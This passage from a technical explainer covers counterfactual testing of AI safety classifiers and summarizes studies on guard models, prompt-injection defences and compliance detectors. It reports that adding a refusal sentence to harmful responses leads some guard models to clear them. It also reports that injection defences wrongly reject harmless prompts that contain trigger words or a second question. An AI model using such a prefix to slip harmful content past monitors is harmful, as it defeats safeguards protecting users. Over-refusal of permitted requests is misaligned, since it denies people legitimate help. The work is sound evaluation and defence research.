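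## Changing the cue and checking the verdict

A baseline can only identify a candidate cue, because a guard model that makes the same errors may be reacting to something else in those prompts. To test whether the guard model uses the cue, the tester edits only the cue, reruns the model and compares the two verdicts. If the model always gives the same verdict for the same text, any difference must come from the edit.

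### Two kinds of cue edit

A cue edit can change either the cue or the correct label while keeping the other the same. The table shows both kinds of edit to the Python question, along with the verdicts of a classifier that recognizes harm and one that flags any text containing "kill".

| Prompt | Edit | Recognizes harm | Flags "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | none | safe | unsafe |
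| "How do I stop a Python process?" | new cue, same correct label | safe | safe |
| "How do I kill my neighbour?" | same cue, new correct label | unsafe | unsafe |

The classifier that relies on "kill" wrongly changes its verdict when the word is replaced but the correct label stays the same. It also wrongly keeps its verdict when an edit changes the correct label but leaves the word in place. Testing with only one kind of edit can be misleading. If the tester only replaced cues, a classifier that calls everything safe would look perfect because it never changes its verdict. A classifier that reacts to every edit would look good if the tester only made edits that change the correct label.

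The tester should record scores as well as verdicts. Replacing "kill" might lower a score from 0.95 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is still "unsafe", even though the word contributed to the score.

Some classifiers react to almost any change in a text, so the tester also needs a control edit, which alters the same texts about as much but leaves the cue alone. For the Python question, the control might replace "Python" with "Java". Suppose the cue edit changes the verdict on 30 of 200 prompts and the control edit changes it on 12. The cue then accounts for about 18 of the changed verdicts, or 9% of the prompts. Because both edits use the same prompts, the tester can also compare them prompt by prompt. If the verdict changes only under the cue edit for 24 prompts, only under the control edit for 6, and under both for 6, the split of 24 to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance.

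In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show that a probe's general reaction to edited input can easily be mistaken for reliance on the edited cue. They trained activation probes on two models that read both images and text. In their MSSBench data, each photograph keeps its recorded label whatever the user asks. Replacing or swapping the requests still changed between 9% and 33% of the probes' verdicts. But new probes trained without the requests ranked the cases about as well or better, so the edits had shifted the original probes' scores even though the requests did not help to predict the labels.

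### Guard models that treat a refusal as a sign of safety

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested refusal as a cue in chatbot responses and included control edits. They first examined the training data. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. In GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner models, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. Developers often collect harmless responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't, which would produce this pattern. But a response that contains a refusal is still harmful if it also gives dangerous information.

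The researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful responses and left the rest of each response unchanged. They used three refusal sentences and, as controls, three sentences that expressed no refusal. The table gives the share of the harmful responses that each guard model first flagged and then cleared after at least one of the three additions. The last column gives the results of the refusal test after a repair.

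| Guard model | Refusal added | Control added | Refusal added, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
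| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the harmful responses, and the refusals made it label more than half of those safe. The controls had almost no effect on it. For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, the effects of refusals and controls differed by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 responses, which could be chance.

WildGuard reacts to more than single words. The opening words of a refusal alone made it label 4.6% of the responses as harmless, and the complete sentence did so for 21.4%. The last words of the same sentence, which express no refusal by themselves, had no effect. Five of the guard models also label whether a response is a refusal, and this label was often inconsistent with their verdict on harm. When a refusal sentence changed the larger Qwen3Guard's verdict to harmless, the refusal label changed in only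 18.6% of cases.

The two Nemotron models were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering other help. Feng and colleagues consider the models' low rates consistent with the training data having played a role. The guard models differ in many other ways, so a stronger test would be to train the same model with and without harmful responses that contain refusals. It is also unclear how many errors the shortcut causes in ordinary use, since such responses are very rare in the two audited datasets.

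To repair seven of the guard models, the researchers kept the models' weights fixed and learned an on/off switch for each attention head and neuron, both small components of a language model. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and those switched off, when run on their own, had to reproduce the mistakes that refusals cause. A penalty kept the switched-off group small, at 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, and the researchers then disabled that group permanently.

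The average share of wrongly cleared responses fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 on unedited responses barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%. The repair also helped when the refusal was elsewhere in the response, and on BeaverTails, a dataset the repair did not use.

Some of this improvement may come from the repaired models flagging more responses overall. Average recall on unedited responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 stayed the same, so precision must have fallen. For the smaller Llama Guard, the reported figures imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. A guard model that flags more responses will also tend to clear fewer after an edit. Lowering the original model's threshold until its recall matches the repaired model's, then comparing the two, would show how much the repair adds.

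### Defences that reject harmless inputs

A shortcut can also make a safety system reject harmless inputs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied this in defences against prompt injection. Some of these defences are separate classifiers, while two others, StruQ and SecAlign, retrain the language model itself to resist injected instructions.

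The researchers tested the effect of position by putting two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. Mistral, an open language model, failed to answer 2.7% of the first questions and 2.3% of the second ones. With SecAlign, it failed to answer 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second. Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first and 90% of the second. The researchers counted any response without a recognizable answer as a refusal, so some of these refusals could be formatting errors.

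Another possible explanation for the Llama result is that its prompts put the second question in a separate field marked as input, and StruQ trains models to give less weight to instructions in data fields. Ignoring the question may therefore be close to the intended behaviour, although the prompt asked for both answers. Mistral's prompts had no separate field, so its results are better evidence that position itself matters.

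Li and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. The classifier ProtectAIv2 rejected 53.9% of these prompts, but only 23.8% after the words were removed. Lakera Guard's rejection rate fell from 58.5% to 47.7%. The rate for a classifier from Deepset hardly changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%, but that classifier also rejects 65.9% of ordinary harmless prompts, so its main problem isn't these words.

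The researchers also claim that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure compares two different sets of prompts, and the prompts with triggers contain three trigger words. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts is a fairer test, and its largest effect is 30 points. The researchers say matched control words had no such effect, but give no figures.

The evidence for a topic shortcut is weaker. Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after retraining with the StruQ defence. The researchers attribute this to topics missing from the defence's training data, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. The retraining may instead have made the model worse at answering questions in general.

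### Compliance detectors that barely use the rule

A compliance detector is a safety classifier that decides whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a privacy law or a platform's policy. A tester can change the rule so that the correct label changes while the case stays the same. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, a prompted judge and the paper's own activation probe this way.

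Their probe, the Internal Compliance Score, needs as few as ten pairs of compliant and violating texts. With $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ as the average activations of the two groups at the last token, the score of a new text with activations $a(x)$ is

$$s(x)=a(x)^{\top}d,\qquad d=\frac{\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}}{\lVert\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}\rVert}$$

A higher score means that the text looks more compliant.

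Before editing any rules, the researchers ran lexical baselines on seven compliance benchmarks. They judged a benchmark unusable if a baseline scored high and their probe did not clearly beat it. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Benchmark | Lexical baseline | Probe | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | no |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | no |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 | no |
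| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | no |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | yes |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | yes |

Some of these baselines take the rule as input, although Sadhu and colleagues describe them all as models that never read it. On SafePyramid, the successful baseline uses only the rule, while one that uses only the conversation scores 0.500. On OmniCompliance, the baseline scores 0.896 with the rule and 0.931 without it. On both, a word-based model can do well without comparing the rule with the case.

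The baseline's DynaBench score comes from training and testing it on different parts of the benchmark's test set. When the researchers trained it on the official training set instead, it scored near chance on the test set. A guard model that had seen only the training set would have had little opportunity to learn the cue. The researchers also audited seven benchmarks of harmful content, where lexical baselines scored 0.77 to 0.90, and judged two of them, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, unusable.

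In another test, the probe and a TF-IDF baseline had the same average score. The researchers trained both on ten datasets and tested them on the eleventh, leaving out each dataset in turn. The table shows four of the eleven results.

| Dataset left out | Probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.623 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.725 |
| TRIDENT-law | 0.549 | 0.865 |
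| Average of all eleven | 0.728 | 0.728 |

The tie is no evidence that the two use the same cues, because their results on individual datasets differ so much. Sadhu and colleagues deleted a field from OmniCompliance that stated each case's outcome, such as a fine, and they attribute the probe's lead on that dataset to this removal of lexical shortcuts. But a baseline trained on the shortened texts reached 0.896. Evidently, words still predict violations there, but they are different words from those in the other ten datasets.

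The researchers then edited the rules in OmniCompliance, training a new probe for each version.

| Text | Probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and case | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Case without a rule | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Case with a shuffled rule | 0.955 | – |
| Case with a rule from another field of law or policy | 0.955 | – |
| Rule without a case | 0.563 | 0.588 |

The last row confirms that the test can detect the loss of useful text. The other rows show that neither predictor needs the rule to predict the labels. This result is mainly about the data, because a newly trained probe can adapt to whatever text remains. Testing whether a finished probe uses the rule requires keeping its weights fixed. The researchers did this with 208 cases, pairing each with a rule that permitted the conduct and then with one that prohibited it. The original probe scored 0.502, so it did not distinguish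 between the two versions.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also scored near chance on these pairs, but they never receive the rule. This limits what they can be used for, but it doesn't show that they ignore information they were given. Latent Policy Guard is more informative because it is designed to apply written policies that the user supplies. On DynaBench, its AUROC was 0.913 with no policy, 0.681 with the correct policy, and 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case. Since the unrelated policy lowered the score almost as much as the correct one, the drop suggests a problem other than misapplying the correct policy. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that any policy takes up space in the guard's limited input and pushes out part of the conversation.

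They then took 182 violations that Latent Policy Guard had flagged and edited its list of policies.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete the violated rule | 44.5% |
| Replace it with a version that permits the conduct | 7.1% |
| Change the order of the rules | 7.5% |
| Add irrelevant rules | 2.7% |

A guard that applied the rules correctly would clear every case after either of the first two edits. Replacing the rule with its opposite had no more effect than changing the order, which should have had none. Yet when the violated rule was in the list, the guard correctly named its position 91% to 95% of the time. It could find the relevant rule, but the rule's content had little influence on the verdict. Deleting the rule did change many verdicts, so the paper's general claim that deletion does not affect guards is too strong.

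### Crossed rules and cases

In the test with 208 cases, a detector could succeed by learning which rules sound permissive and which sound strict. Sadhu and colleagues removed this cue by pairing each of two rules with each of two cases. In one example, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The cases are a dormant retail account and a dormant institutional account, each containing $2,500, so each rule allows simplified checks for only one of them.

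| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the label. The invented responses that opened with "Sure" had the same pattern, but here combining the two parts is the correct way to do the task. The researchers built 200 such groups of four. The table gives the AUROC and the share of groups with all four verdicts right.

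| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF on the rule, the case or both | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Original probe, three language models | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed data | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Prompted judge, immediate answer | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Same judge, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Random guessing would get all four verdicts right in 6.25% of groups. A detector that ignores the rule gives a case the same verdict under both rules, so it never gets all four right. This explains the scores near zero.

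Step-by-step reasoning was the clear exception. The judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, improved from chance to 0.849 when it could write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers ran this version on only 40 groups with one prompt, and the 95% interval for the share of groups with all four verdicts right is 59% to 85%. The result shows that the task can be solved, but a larger judge might do well without written reasoning.

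A detector can also score low on these groups without ignoring the rule. It has to find the right limit and compare two numbers, and a guard model could use the rule and still fail at that. The replaced rules in the test of Latent Policy Guard came from the same groups, so this explanation applies there too. A simpler edit, such as replacing a ban with an explicit permission, would help show whether a model ignores the rule or fails at the comparison. The original probe had already failed on rules that permit or prohibit, so weak arithmetic is less likely to explain its result.

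### Matched pairs

Testers can use published sets of matched cases, such as XSTest and HateCheck, instead of writing edits for every classifier. A rule that looks only at a word shared by a harmful and a harmless case gives both the same verdict, so it gets exactly one of them right. The best measure is therefore the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right. Such a rule scores 0% on this measure, even though its accuracy is 50%.

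Current guard models do well on XSTest. Sadhu and colleagues measured how often several systems flagged the safe prompts in XSTest and in the hard part of ORBench, where the safe prompts resemble harmful ones.

| System | Flagged in XSTest | Flagged in ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TF-IDF baseline | 40.6% | 40.6% |

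WildGuard's 1.2% is consistent with the high precision that Tasawong and colleagues found for it on XSTest. But XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train their models on similar prompts. Over-flagging still seems common, judging by the ORBench figures, although some of those prompts may have debatable labels. Llama Guard's zeros are less impressive because this version flags very little at its normal threshold. XSTest remains useful for catching a guard model that reacts strongly to single words, but a pass is little evidence of how the model handles other cues. Researchers also still use contrasts like those in HateCheck, for example in the multilingual tests by Sabadin and colleagues.

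Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to images. They paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, so a classifier that saw only the photograph could not beat chance. This removed the image cue but left a strong cue in the text. A probe given each request with a plain grey image reached an AUROC of 0.9645, slightly better than the 0.9390 of a probe given the photograph instead. After the researchers dropped every pair containing a word from a list of 80 hazard words, the text-only probe still reached 0.9760 on the remaining 133 pairs, so harmful and harmless requests must also differ in how people phrase them.

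One experiment removed both cues by pairing a safe scene and a dangerous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. In each group of four cases, only the request to act in the dangerous scene is unsafe. A probe given only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Probes on the combined activations ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for one language model and 93.0% for the other.

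This is good evidence that the activations contain information about both the scene and the request, but weaker evidence that the models combine them. A probe can add one point for a dangerous scene and one for a request to act, and the unsafe case will have the highest total. Probes given separately processed images and texts did almost as well, with 93.0% and 85.9%. Adding points does not work for the crossed bank rules, because the combined total of the two violations would always equal that of the two compliant cases.

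### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit may change the correct label by accident. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to tests that add many suspicious words to a prompt, because the words can alter the meaning or provide real evidence of harm. Tasawong and colleagues used a test of this kind. If 10% of the edits in a test change the correct label, a perfect classifier will change its verdict on that 10% and appear to use the cue. To prevent this, annotators can label both versions blind, and the tester can drop the items where the intended label doesn't hold. Sadhu and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating their labels from the numbers in the text. They also inspected 45 of the 200 groups and found only minor language errors in four of them.

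Edited text can also be unnatural. A classifier may fail on shuffled words because it wasn't trained on text like that, whatever cues it uses on normal prompts. Even a change of order can matter. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule after the case instead of before it, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.668. The probe reads the activations at the last token, so it depends heavily on how a text ends. For such a probe, a control edit needs to be in the same place as the cue edit and of similar length.

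Finally, an edit can introduce a new cue. This is more likely when a language model writes the edits, as in the harmless rewrites that Wang and colleagues used, because its style may differ from the original writers'. The tester can train a lexical baseline to distinguish edited items from originals. If the baseline does this easily, the classifier could be responding to the same differences. The tester then needs a control for the added text, like the one Xu and Gao used when they moved the end of an agent's reasoning.

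An unchanged verdict also needs careful interpretation, because the rest of the text may contain the same information as the cue. Deleting the stated outcomes from OmniCompliance lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the case descriptions still revealed most of the labels. Similarly, a classifier could rely on both the wording of a refusal and its apologetic tone, so removing only one might not change the verdict. If the tester suspects several related cues, it is worth editing them separately and then all together.
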